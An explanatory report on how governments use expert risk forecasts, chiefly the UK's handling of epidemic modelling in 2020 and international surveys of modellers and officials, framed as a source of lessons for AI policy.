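# Why governments heed or ignore expert risk forecasts: epidemic models and the lessons for AI policy

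## What counts as a risk forecast, and what counts as heeding one?

A risk forecast is an expert estimate of how likely or how large a future harm is. Volcanologists make these estimates about eruptions, intelligence analysts about wars, epidemiologists about outbreaks and, more recently, computer scientists about advanced artificial intelligence. Governments are the most important audience because few others can evacuate a city, close schools or stockpile a vaccine for a whole population. They have acted on some warnings within days, on others only once the harm was obvious to everyone, and on others not at all.

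Epidemics are a good place to study why governments heed or ignore forecasts. Epidemiologists forecast disease with mathematical models, which combine what they know about the germ, how often people meet and how people behave to calculate how infections will grow. People are bad at doing this arithmetic by intuition. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the debate over relaxing social distancing at Christmas 2020. If each infected person infects two others during the holiday and 0.8 others under lockdown, every day of relaxation takes five days of lockdown to undo.

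The written record is also unusually extensive, at least in Britain, where the government published much of the modelling it received during the Covid-19 pandemic. Other governments were less open about the evidence behind their decisions, as van Elsland, O'Hare and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team*. Any account of how governments use forecasts therefore relies more on British cases.

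### One outbreak, three kinds of number

Suppose a new virus reaches a mid-sized country. On 1 March it infects 1,000 people a day, and daily infections are doubling every week. The health minister asks her modellers what to expect on 12 April, six weeks later.

Suppose an epidemic is causing 1,000 new infections a day, and the number doubles every week. If people go on meeting one another as they do now, it will reach 64,000 a day in six weeks. That is a projection, or scenario, which is what a model gives if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. To make a forecast, the modellers have to judge how people will behave as the hospitals fill, and put a probability on each possibility. They might give a 30% chance that infections level off at 1,000 a day, a 50% chance that growth slows to one doubling a fortnight and infections reach 8,000, and a 20% chance of 64,000 or more.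 That 20% might include a 2% chance that infections double every six days and reach 128,000. British planners would use a figure like this as their reasonable worst case, the most severe outcome that they treat as plausible enough to prepare for, and would plan hospital beds for it without expecting it to happen.

Suppose people are frightened and stay at home, and 12 April brings 9,000 infections. A newspaper compares this with the 64,000 and reports that the modellers were wrong by a factor of seven. But the 64,000 was for a case in which nobody changed their behaviour, and people did change it. The modellers' forecast, which the newspaper didn't print, gave 8,000 as the most likely value and was fairly accurate.

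Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*. Forecasts are unconditional statements about what to expect, while scenario projections depend on conditions whose probability modellers do not usually state. If a set of scenarios covers the main uncertainties and somebody assigns a probability to each, the set becomes a forecast. The minister's modellers did this with their 30, 50 and 20%.

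Researchers use the word "forecast" differently. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the report of a modelling workshop, defines a projection as holding present conditions constant and a scenario as changing them, and objects to calling both "forecasts". *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting* reserves "forecast" for predictions already checked against data. What matters for a government is whether anyone has claimed that the number will come true.

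The *Medium-Term Projections* (2021) from SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of the UK government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), carry a note that they "are not forecasts or predictions". They are dated 26 May, but because weeks pass between infection and hospital admission, the data could not yet reflect the relaxation of Covid rules on 17 May. The group therefore told readers to treat the figures as what might have happened without the relaxation.

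*Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* fits three growth curves to official reports of the current Ebola-type outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had reached 2,073 cases by mid-July 2026. The curves give about 2,435, 3,508 and 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027, and the highest assumes that the recent daily increase simply continues. The paper calls these planning scenarios. An official who saw only the highest figure would prepare for an epidemic more than four times the size of the lowest, and could not tell from the number alone which assumption it rested on.

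Another mistake is to treat a reasonable worst case as a forecast. The UK government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), defines reasonable worst cases as the worst plausible version of a risk after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) builds the scenarios in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) in a similar way and says they are "not a prediction". But in both exercises analysts also score how likely the scenario is, and that score is a risk forecast. For the pandemic, it is 5–25% over five years. Anyone who says only that half the country will fall ill leaves out that likelihood.

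### From warning to action

The meteorologist Allan Murphy held that forecasts have value only through the decisions they influence. On that view, a government heeds a forecast when it makes a decision that it would not have made, or would have made later, without the forecast. Reading a forecast, or citing it to support a decision already made, does not count as heeding it.

To be heeded, a warning has to reach someone with the power to act. That person has to understand it, believe it and decide what to do, and the decision has to be carried out while it can still help. The process can fail at any of these steps, and the failures look much alike from outside. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask why officials accept some warnings of war and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others.

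Experts tend to underrate how hard it is to get a warning through to officials, because warnings are rare in their own work. Officials get them constantly, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for the interest behind the claim, according to Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*. He found that many warnings of conflict were also too vague to understand properly because the warner hedged about how likely the harm was, when it would come and how large it would be. The warners most likely to be believed had already met the decision-maker, had a good track record, and shared the decision-maker's broad political outlook. The influence of shared politics is uncomfortable because a forecaster's politics are no guide to whether the forecast is right.

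Officials may believe a warning and still have nothing to decide. Meyer advises people who issue warnings to include a range of possible actions, but adds that they can lose credibility by recommending something politically unthinkable. Runge and colleagues reviewed 17 rounds of projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which pooled the work of many modelling teams. Eight of those rounds varied only uncertainties such as new variants or waning immunity, and compared no policy options. They were useful mostly for showing agencies what might be coming, but officials had to work out the response themselves. In *A framework for considering the utility of models when facing tough decisions*, Thompson, McClure and colleagues (2022) argue that a model must work, people must understand it, and politicians must be able to defend what follows from it. This is advice rather than a tested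 finding, but it allows for cases where officials understand a good model and still cannot defend acting on it.

The Hub also needed time to design each round of scenarios, between 3 and 86 days with a median of about a month. That is tolerable for projections that look three months to two years ahead, but in the invented outbreak daily infections would grow about 25-fold in a month. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues note that in March 2020 cases in Britain and several other European countries were doubling every three days, so a country that doubled its hospital beds overnight would have gained three days.

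### Believing a forecast and doing nothing

A minister who believes a forecast should not necessarily act on it. Meteorologists have for decades used a calculation that shows why.

Under the cost-loss rule, a decision-maker should act when the cost of acting (C) is less than the probability of the harm (p) times the loss it would cause (L) times the share of that loss the action would prevent (e). In other words, she should act when p is greater than C / (e × L). Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the simplest version, in which the action prevents the whole loss and e is 1. In that case, a governor who can evacuate a coastal city for a tenth of what a hurricane would cost should order the evacuation once the probability of the hurricane passes 10%.

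Suppose closing public venues costs 1 billion, and infections at 64,000 a day would overwhelm the hospitals and cost the country 20 billion. If closure would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of reaching that level is above 1/20, or 5%. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10%. The modellers put the chance at 20%, so the minister should close the venues in either case. But if the only measure that works is a long shutdown costing 6 billion, the threshold is 30% even if the shutdown prevents the whole loss, and a minister who fully accepts the forecast should leave the country open.

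Misreading a projection can lead to bad decisions. A minister who takes 64,000 as a forecast acts as if p were close to 100% and orders the 6 billion shutdown. A colleague who has learned that projections are "not predictions" may set p at zero and refuse even the 1 billion closure, which was well worth its cost.

So ignoring a forecast is sometimes the right decision. If a hundred outbreaks each have a 3% chance of causing the 20 billion loss, closing venues every time costs 100 billion and prevents about three disasters, worth 60 billion. Doing nothing is the better policy, even though officials will have been warned about the roughly three disasters that occur. If the probability is 20%, closing every time still costs 100 billion but saves 400 billion, although about eighty of the hundred closures will respond to false alarms, meaning warnings that are not followed by the harm. Because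 good policy can lead to both disasters and false alarms, a single instance of either is poor evidence that anybody decided badly.

The rule is hard to apply. The probability has to be the chance of harm if the government does nothing new, because a minister cannot decide whether to respond using a forecast that already assumes her response. The loss includes deaths, and somebody has to put a figure on them. The cost includes the illness and misery that the measures cause. People will choose different figures for the loss and the cost, and so will reasonably act at different probabilities. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, allows for this by scoring forecasts across a range of cost-loss ratios, from those of users who should act on a small chance of a severe event to those of users who should wait until they are confident.

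After a season of forecasts, weather forecasters can also check their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Pandemics are too rare for this check, so their probabilities come in wide bands, which may not settle whether to act. Under the British figure of 5–25% over five years, a preparedness programme that costs 1 billion and would save 20 billion in a pandemic is worth buying anywhere in the band. If it would save only 10 billion, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 10%, so two officials who both accept the forecast can disagree about the programme without either making a mistake.

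### Why influence is hard to prove

To show that a government heeded a forecast, we have to know what it would have done without the forecast, which we can never observe. We can see only the forecast and the decision, and many people have an interest in claiming that one led to the other.

Officials cite models after the event because a model makes a decision look well founded. Journalists then make the story more coherent than it was. In *Domesticating models*, Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues (2022) read 111 British newspaper articles from the first three months of 2020 alongside the government's scientific papers. They argue that once lockdown had begun, the press constructed an account in which modelling had guided policy all along, although ministers had for some weeks used modelling to justify waiting. Policy also shapes modelling. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues describe civil servants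 turning a policy question into something modellers can calculate, then turning the answer into advice. A policy may therefore match a model because officials had the policy in mind when they commissioned the work.

Modellers' own reports are also an unreliable guide to whether their work informed decisions. *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, a review of Covid-19 modelling, identifies four studies whose authors said the work had informed decisions, and says others probably had done so without declaring it.

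A citation in a policy document is weak evidence about an emergency decision if it appears months later. Van Elsland and colleagues, most of them members of the Imperial College team whose influence they were measuring, found 1,746 references to the team's work in policy documents from 41 countries. On average, a reference came 256 days after publication, and fewer than a quarter of the outputs were cited within two months. Only a quarter of the documents citing the most cited output came from governments, while 45% came from think tanks. The count may also miss the team's strongest influence, because it left out the 116 papers released by the British government, which were among the most likely to have reached ministers.

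Documents and inquiries show what information officials had and when they had it. They can disprove a claim that a forecast influenced a decision by showing that the decision came first, but they seldom reveal reasons that nobody wrote down. Interviews and surveys can recover some of those reasons, but the people answering know how things turned out and have reputations to protect.

Engelmann and colleagues compare two accounts of the same weeks in early 2020. Evans, working from SAGE's minutes and other policy papers, concluded that ministers and advisers had delayed because they wanted too much certainty. Rhodes and Lancaster added interviews with modellers, and described a sense of urgency that built up among many people at once. Engelmann and colleagues object that both accounts start from the lockdown and work backwards. Meyer makes a similar complaint about research on war. He thinks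 scholars overestimate how many real warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone.

Experiments avoid hindsight. Researchers randomly assign people different versions of a forecast and compare their choices, so each group's choices indicate what the other would have chosen with a different version. Experiments are less realistic, though, because the participants are often members of the public, and even officials usually choose on paper, without a budget to defend or a cabinet to persuade. An experiment can therefore show that a forecast's wording changes people's judgements without showing that it would change what a government does.

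## What did the British government do with epidemic models in 2020?

Three times in 2020, modellers warned the British government that Covid-19 would overwhelm its hospitals unless it did more. In March ministers kept to a gentler plan until the middle of the month, then shut the country down within a week. In September they rejected a short lockdown, then ordered a longer one six weeks later. Boris Johnson was prime minister throughout, with Patrick Vallance as chief scientific adviser and Chris Whitty as chief medical officer for England, so a change of leadership cannot explain the different responses.

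Much of the evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett. It has published briefings, emails and minutes from 2020, along with statements that witnesses wrote about three years later. The 2020 documents are better evidence of what influenced ministers because they were written without hindsight.

### March 2020: the plan to slow the epidemic

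The government had its reasonable worst-case scenario by the end of February. In a briefing dated 28 February, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the Cabinet Office official Katharine Hammond wrote that the virus might infect about 80% of the population and kill up to 1% of those infected. SPI-M's modellers estimated that this would mean about 520,000 deaths, according to Engelmann and colleagues. Hammond added that other patients might die because the NHS had no room for them, but that nobody had yet modelled these deaths.

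Forecasts of half a million deaths did not lead the government to a decision. Newspapers printed such figures for weeks with little sign of alarm, treating them as a theoretical upper limit. Ministers could read them the same way, because the worst case assumed that nobody tried to slow the epidemic, and the government had a plan to slow it.

Under that plan, which officials called mitigation, a single wave of infection would pass through the country, but with a lower and later peak. SPI-M's modellers assumed that if the government suppressed the virus altogether, it would return once the restrictions ended and make just as many people ill. On that assumption, timing mattered most, because measures that began too early would burden people before the danger was greatest. So the modelling gave ministers a reason to wait. On 12 March they asked only people with symptoms to isolate, and said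 that "careful modelling" lay behind their decisions.

A SAGE paper of 11 March, quoted in a chronology from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), gave the aim as reducing the time for which the NHS would be over capacity, with no expectation of avoiding this altogether. The paper also warned that the plan might fail because deaths, or the demand on hospitals, might make it "politically impossible not to intensify control measures".

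Several things reduced the influence of the warnings. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave colleagues unjustified assurances about his department's ability to cope, and that its most senior official failed to correct them. Few people could get a test, so the advisers did not know how far the virus had spread. According to BBC News, Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus, and thought it best to wait for the World Health Organization.

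Figures on hospital beds led the government to abandon the plan. On 9 March Cobra, the government's emergency committee, discussed three measures, and NHS analysts estimated their effect on hospitals. In the document now published as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COBR brief* (2023), the analysts told the committee that in the worst case, with 81% of people infected, demand for beds would far exceed supply before the epidemic peaked. Demand would exceed supply even if only 20% were infected. They also asked readers not to treat the results as a forecast, since they followed entirely from the assumptions.

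Another paper from that month, in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), gives the projected shortage of beds. In the worst case, England would be 780,000 beds short, Scotland 77,000 and Wales 49,000. With two of the measures in place, the shortfalls would still be 328,000, 37,000 and 24,000. The NHS had about 100,000 beds, of which about 30,000 were available. February's figure of half a million deaths had assumed no plan. Even with much of the plan adopted, England's shortfall alone would be more than three times the NHS's total number of beds.

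Modellers were coming to the same conclusion. On 10 March Steven Riley, an epidemiologist on SPI-M, sent his colleagues a short paper based on a fairly simple model. He argued that managing the epidemic as one wave would overwhelm critical care and kill several times more people than the worst case allowed for. He expected frightened people to then stay at home voluntarily, so the economy would suffer much as it would in a lockdown. He proposed strict measures for a fixed period, to allow time to develop a better strategy. The same day, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London emailed a paper on the timing of such measures to Ben Warner, an adviser in Johnson's office. Ferguson was extremely keen for Johnson to see it, according to evidence cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023).

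Other SPI-M teams tested Riley's argument over the following days and agreed. On 16 March the group advised that the existing approach was very unlikely to keep critical care from being overwhelmed, but that adding general social distancing and school closures probably would. SAGE changed its advice that day.

The Imperial College Covid-19 Response Team's *Report 9* (2020), also published on 16 March, projected roughly half a million deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 under the best version of mitigation. So even if the government's plan worked, it would only halve the deaths, and hospitals would still be overwhelmed. The alternative was suppression, which meant cutting contact between people sharply enough to shrink the epidemic, perhaps for as long as 18 months, until a vaccine arrived.

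The minutes of Cobra's meeting that day, in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), give this reason for the change of policy: "On the basis of the NHS capacity model, further action should be taken." Newspapers credited the Imperial team instead. The NHS model and the Imperial team's work are connected, because the NHS analysts used SAGE's assumptions and SAGE relied on modellers such as Ferguson. Still, the evidence that ministers heeded the NHS model is stronger than the evidence that they heeded the Imperial report.

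Johnson asked people to avoid social contact on 16 March, announced school closures on the 18th, closed pubs and theatres on the 20th and ordered people to stay at home on the 23rd. The stay-at-home order came a week after SAGE changed its advice, 13 days after Riley's paper and 24 days after Hammond's briefing. Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, dates the delay from even earlier and calls February "a lost month".

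Each of those days mattered because infections were growing quickly. On 16 March Johnson told the country that cases could double every five or six days, as Brooks-Pollock and colleagues record. In a 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson estimated that the doubling time in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. Infections would grow at most 2.6-fold in a week at the rate Johnson gave, compared with 3.2-fold to 3.7-fold at Ferguson's.

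### September 2020: the circuit breaker

By September ministers had lived through one wave, and the case for acting needed hardly any modelling. In a briefing of 19 September, *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures* (Edmunds, 2020), John Edmunds, a modeller on SAGE, estimated that infections were doubling every seven to eight days. He pointed out that the virus had infected about 7% of the population and killed around 50,000 people, and that around half a million more would die if it spread through the other 93%. Scaling up the deaths in proportion gives a higher figure, about 660,000.

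Two days later SAGE advised, in a paper the UK government has since published, that failing to act would lead to a very large epidemic with "catastrophic consequences". It listed measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately. The first was a circuit breaker, a short lockdown meant to bring infections back to a low level.

Modellers expected a modest benefit from the circuit breaker. According to the accompanying analysis, also published by the UK government, 14 days of much reduced transmission in October could put the epidemic back by 28 days. If restrictions started on 1 October, infections would fall by 15 October to their level of 17 September. If the old growth then resumed, they would return to their 1 October level by 29 October. Ministers might have used the four weeks to improve testing or move closer to a vaccine, but they would then have needed another circuit breaker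 or some other measure.

A paper on the same options, held by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), called the evidence on the measures' benefits and harms "weak" and said the harms were even harder to estimate than the benefits. Ministers had therefore been warned of catastrophe and told that nobody knew precisely how much good or harm the measures would do.

Johnson also consulted scientists other than his usual advisers. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he wrote that he heard nothing compelling enough to change course, and that the consultation gave him more confidence in the scientific advice he was getting. He still declined the first measure on SAGE's list. England already had the "rule of six", which limited most gatherings to six people. On 22 September he added an appeal to work from home and a 10pm closing time for pubs, and in October he introduced three tiers of local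 restrictions. Hallett found that the rule of six and the tiers were unlikely to work.

Infections kept rising, though apparently more slowly than Edmunds had feared. *Six Times The Government Could Have Done More*, a HuffPost UK article, gives 4,368 new cases on 21 September and 17,234 in mid-October. Cases therefore doubled about every eleven days, although case counts also depend on how many people get tested. *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, by Garden Court North, a barristers' chambers that represents bereaved families, quotes the Inquiry's finding that Johnson repeatedly changed his mind during September and October.

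After he refused a circuit breaker, England had a four-week lockdown in November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown or possibly avoided it. The cost-loss rule can be used to defend his refusal, since a circuit breaker was costly and would have prevented only part of the loss, but that defence compares a circuit breaker with no lockdown at all.

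Wales came closest to testing this. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Hallett found that it came too late to reduce transmission significantly. From August to December, Wales had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four nations. She attributes this to the failure of local restrictions and to relaxing the rules too quickly. Scotland used strict local measures promptly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The comparison supports acting early more than it supports the circuit breaker itself.

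### 31 October 2020: an out-of-date slide

Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England on 31 October. It began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice of 21 September reached him. He warned that deaths might otherwise reach several thousand a day. At the same press conference, Vallance and Whitty showed slides of what might happen without further action. One curve, from modellers at Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day in December.

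The projected curve could not show what would happen under the restrictions already in force. It was also out of date. The modellers had produced it in early October, before the tier system began, and more recent work by the Cambridge group gave much lower figures. The curve projected roughly 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, several times the number hospitals were recording, so critics could show it was wrong without building their own model.

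On 5 November the UK Statistics Authority, the independent body that oversees official statistics, criticised the government's use of data. It said ministers and officials should publish figures and assumptions when they cite them in public, because not doing so could confuse people and undermine their confidence. The Authority's regulatory arm calls such publication "intelligent transparency" and told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that it is fundamental to public trust in statistics.

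The slide probably did not cause the lockdown, because ministers had already decided on it before the public saw the slide at the announcement. The case for restrictions did not depend on the slide either. Infections had been rising since the summer, and SAGE had called for stronger measures in September. But the curve was the most memorable figure of the day, and people who doubted the lockdown could easily attack it. The government had also failed to make clear when modellers had made the projection, which mattered a great deal when the epidemic could double in a week or two.

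### Did a week's delay cost 23,000 lives?

In her Module 2 report on these decisions, published on 20 November 2025, Hallett summed up the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". She accepted that the lockdown of 23 March was necessary by then, but found that ministers' own delays had left them no choice. If they had introduced the voluntary measures of 16 March sooner, she wrote, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary.

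The Inquiry's most widely reported finding was that a mandatory lockdown beginning on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. In its executive summary, the Inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" this.

The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and from a paper by Knock and colleagues at Imperial, who fitted a model of the epidemic to data on infections, hospital patients and deaths in England, then ran it again with the measures brought forward. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Inquiry got 23,000 by subtracting the estimated deaths in that second run from the actual deaths. Knock and colleagues estimated that there would have been 25,600 deaths instead of 48,600, with an uncertainty interval of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure. Earlier measures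 could therefore have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives, and that range doesn't account for possible errors in the model's structure.

Ed Humpherson, who heads the regulator, raised two objections in his letter. The first was that the word "established" made an estimate sound like a fact. The second was that the executive summary mentioned only the lockdown, although the model's alternative history moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, as Ferguson confirmed to Humpherson.

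The second point matters more because it shows that ministers could not have saved the 23,000 lives just by following their advisers. In the modelled history, people begin avoiding one another on 9 March, before Riley had circulated his paper and a week before SAGE recommended general social distancing. The figure is better read as an estimate of the deaths that resulted from a slow response by advisers and ministers together, and it can't be used to estimate how many resulted from ministers ignoring advice.

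Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who have long criticised lockdown policy, complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that the Inquiry states conclusions such as "too little, too late" without thorough justification, and never asks why scientific advisers accepted assumptions that later proved wrong. In a later post, quoted at length in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), they respond to the 23,000 figure by writing that "Scenario models are 'what ifs'". They argue that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They also point out that many people had cut their travel and contacts before 23 March, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of fear.

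These are fair criticisms of a figure presented as fact, and they are awkward for the Inquiry, which itself criticised ministers for failing to distinguish forecasts from scenarios. But the critics are mistaken if, as Johnston reports, they say the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal. *Science Translational Medicine* published Knock and colleagues' paper in 2021.

Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He conceded that "established" was "too definitive" and noted that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" saved that many people. But he kept the conclusion, which he said was based on all the evidence and not on one model.

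His claim about the direction of the effect is well supported. Infections were more than tripling each week, so the same measures a week earlier would have started when the epidemic was less than a third of the size. That arithmetic alone implies that acting earlier would have saved even more lives than the model's estimate, provided that people would have complied as readily before hospitals filled up, which nobody can know. The evidence that an earlier response would have saved many lives, probably thousands, is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

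### Three readings of March 2020

The Inquiry's documents can be used to test the rival accounts of these weeks by Evans, by Rhodes and Lancaster, and by Engelmann and colleagues, all of whom wrote without access to those documents.

Some of the documents support Evans, who blames the delay on a demand for too much certainty. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues explain that SPI-M sought at least two independent analyses of every policy question, because a single model is of limited use. This protects against mistakes but takes time, and infections were doubling about every four days. In his later statement to the Inquiry, Ferguson complained of the "conservatism" of SPI-M and SAGE in requiring comparable estimates. He led one of the teams that had to meet this requirement, so he isn't a neutral witness.

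But a high standard of proof explains only part of the delay. Hammond's briefing gave ministers the worst case on 28 February, and BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that Graham Medley, SPI-M's co-chair, told the Inquiry it was clear in February that the NHS would be overwhelmed. When ministers did act, they acted on hospital figures that NHS analysts had labelled preliminary. Advisers asked for strong evidence before they would recommend disruptive measures, but they did not ask for equally strong evidence that waiting was safe. The plan to wait rested on the assumption that a suppressed epidemic would return, and SPI-M had based its earliest projections on a 2013 model of pandemic influenza.

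Rhodes and Lancaster think that models became good enough to act on through the people who used them, and the way the figures reached Johnson and Cobra supports this. Ferguson emailed an adviser who could show his paper to Johnson, rather than relying on the committee system to deliver it. According to a statement from NHS England to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), NHS analysts spent the whole of 1 March with outside modellers to understand the modellers' assumptions and results. The bed figures that reached Cobra came out of that contact. But the account does not explain the timing. A growing sense of urgency among many people would explain a lockdown on 16 March, on the 23rd, or a week later, so it is hard to think of a document that would count against the account.

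Engelmann and colleagues claim that models first justified delay and gained their authority later. The documents support the first half of this claim well, since the SAGE paper of 11 March and the announcement of the 12th both show the government using modelling to defend a plan to wait. The evidence for the second half is weaker. They suggest that models gained their authority once the modellers' conclusions matched what the press and public already expected, after Italy had locked down and journalists had begun asking why Britain had not. Yet Riley circulated his paper on 10 March, before most British newspapers turned against the government, and hospital planners produced the NHS bed figures independently of the press. The Cobra minute of 16 March, the day of the decision, also records a model as the reason for acting, so journalists didn't invent that connection afterwards, though they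 may have attached it to the wrong model.

Officials claimed less influence for the new modelling in public than they recorded in private, although minutes can make a decision look better than it was. On 16 March, Vallance told journalists that the difference between the old approach and the new one was only "semantic", but SAGE's minutes for the same day record that its advice had changed.

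## What did officials in other countries say made a model usable?

Britain had a standing group of modellers before Covid-19, but many other countries had to assemble one during the emergency. Officials and modellers in those countries have since told researchers what helped. These accounts are weaker evidence than minutes and emails, though they cover far more countries.

Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, interviewed 27 people from 13 countries and jurisdictions for about an hour each. Fifteen were academic modellers, and the rest were policymakers, senior government figures or independent advisers. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people from 46 countries online, interviewed 13 at greater length and analysed 11 of those interviews. Respondents said they had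 joined discussions of Covid policy or supplied evidence to them.

### Where the modellers worked

Hadley and colleagues sorted countries by how their modellers were organised and how closely the government worked with them. "Inside" in the table means the main modelling team was part of the government.

| Arrangement | Countries and closeness to government |
|---|---|
| One team | Hong Kong (high), Japan (very high), Peru (inside) |
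| Small teams working as one | South Africa (high) |
| Several teams, each with its own model | Kenya and the UK (high), New Zealand (very high), Canada and Colombia (inside) |
| Teams working in isolation | South Korea and Uganda (medium) |
| A mixture of one team and several | France (medium), Australia (high) |

South Africa had too few modellers to put the same question to two teams, so the teams divided the questions among themselves. Countries with several teams could compare their answers. In South Korea and Uganda, teams reported separately to the government, and non-modellers had to combine the results.

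Interviewees described more similar experiences when their countries had similar arrangements than when their countries were in the same region or equally rich. Hadley and colleagues found no best arrangement, but they suspect isolated teams are ineffective. Modellers in South Korea and Uganda struggled to find colleagues and support.

Having several modelling teams helps only if somebody reconciles their answers. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response* (Rao, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 papers on modelling and policy. In one, officials in North Carolina became more confident when models agreed and less certain when the models disagreed, which is how they should react. But in the Eastern Mediterranean, conflicting results left decision-makers confused and mistrustful, and some lost interest in models altogether. Britain avoided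 this by having its modelling group agree on a common view, though this took time.

### What officials wanted to know

Christen and colleagues asked which figures forecasters had communicated. The most common were the projected effect of interventions (65%), the size of the epidemic's peak (64%) and the share of people infected, or prevalence (62%). In high-income countries, 81% of respondents named the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Respondents in low-income countries rarely named it, and most often named the effect of interventions.

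This difference makes sense if officials want help with a particular choice. One policymaker described "a binary decision, do I need to order more tests", for which a precise estimate added little. An Icelandic official said decision-makers often wanted to know only whether things would get twice as bad, half as bad or stay about the same. A rough answer like that is enough to apply the cost-loss rule unless the probability is close to the threshold for acting.

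Some of the clearest reports of officials using forecasts concern small decisions. In Malawi, an interviewee said forecasts helped officials choose sites for treatment centres and direct support to street vendors and truck drivers during lockdowns. In Madagascar, officials used daily forecasts to adjust ambulance deployment. Decisions like these are probably easier to base on a forecast than a national lockdown is, because officials can reverse them within days and seldom have to defend them in public.

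For larger decisions, a minister also needs to know what the measures would cost. Modellers in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Peru told Hadley and colleagues that they had compared costs and benefits in some form. Interviewees in Britain, Colombia and France said their modellers had not. Officials there could have learned from the models how many lives a closure might save, but would have needed another source for its costs.

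Speed also mattered. Late delivery was the most common complaint among Christen's respondents from upper-middle-income countries, although only five people made it. The delay often began before anyone ran a model, and an official in Madagascar, for example, blamed late data. In *Lessons learned from COVID-19 modelling efforts for policy decision-making*, Owek, Guleid and colleagues (2024) heard from modellers who worked around the clock because officials wanted results quickly. Their study drew on 147 researchers and 57 policymakers and advisers in 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, and conducted its interviews in 2022, when memories were fresher.

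### Whom officials believed

Christen and colleagues also asked what had given people confidence in a forecast. The table gives the share of respondents who chose each of three reasons.

| Reason for confidence | High income (25 people) | Upper-middle (12) | Lower-middle (35) | Low income (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the modellers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Talking directly to the modellers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
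| Seeing the uncertainty stated explicitly | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |

Christen and colleagues conclude that credibility often rested less on statistical sophistication than on personal familiarity and institutional ties, particularly in poorer countries, but their figures support a narrower claim. In high-income countries, about as many respondents valued explicit uncertainty as valued knowing the modellers' work. In the poorer groups, many more respondents valued familiarity with the modellers than explicit uncertainty, but only because fewer people there valued explicit uncertainty. Respondents in these groups cited personal contact less often than those in high-income countries did, perhaps because they had fewer chances to meet the modellers.

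A modeller's earlier work may be the best evidence of competence available to an official who cannot check the equations, so knowing that work is different from liking the modeller.

Many officials were in that position, but the paper's abstract and results section give different figures. According to the abstract, 47% of respondents in the two poorer groups of countries had colleagues who did not understand the modelling method, compared with 3% in high-income countries. The gap is smaller in the results section, where the figures are 32% in low-income countries, 22% in lower-middle-income countries and 15% in high-income countries. The abstract's 3% is the one respondent out of 33 in high-income countries who admitted to not understanding the method personally. About five of the 33 said it of their colleagues, so some respondents may have overrated their own understanding.

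The 72% who valued explicit uncertainty in high-income countries were 18 of 25 people, and the 23% in low-income countries were 3 of 13. Even if those 13 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 50%. The difference between richer and poorer countries is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the groups are too small to measure it precisely.

Interviewees said trust grew in several ways. Some researchers in Owek's study worked inside policymaking bodies, and some officials were attached to research institutes, where they learned how modellers arrive at their results. In some places researchers and officials chose the questions together, which made the answers more relevant and gave officials a stake in them. Rao and colleagues report that technical teams and the policy task force in Nigeria held regular evening calls so that modellers could answer new questions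 quickly.

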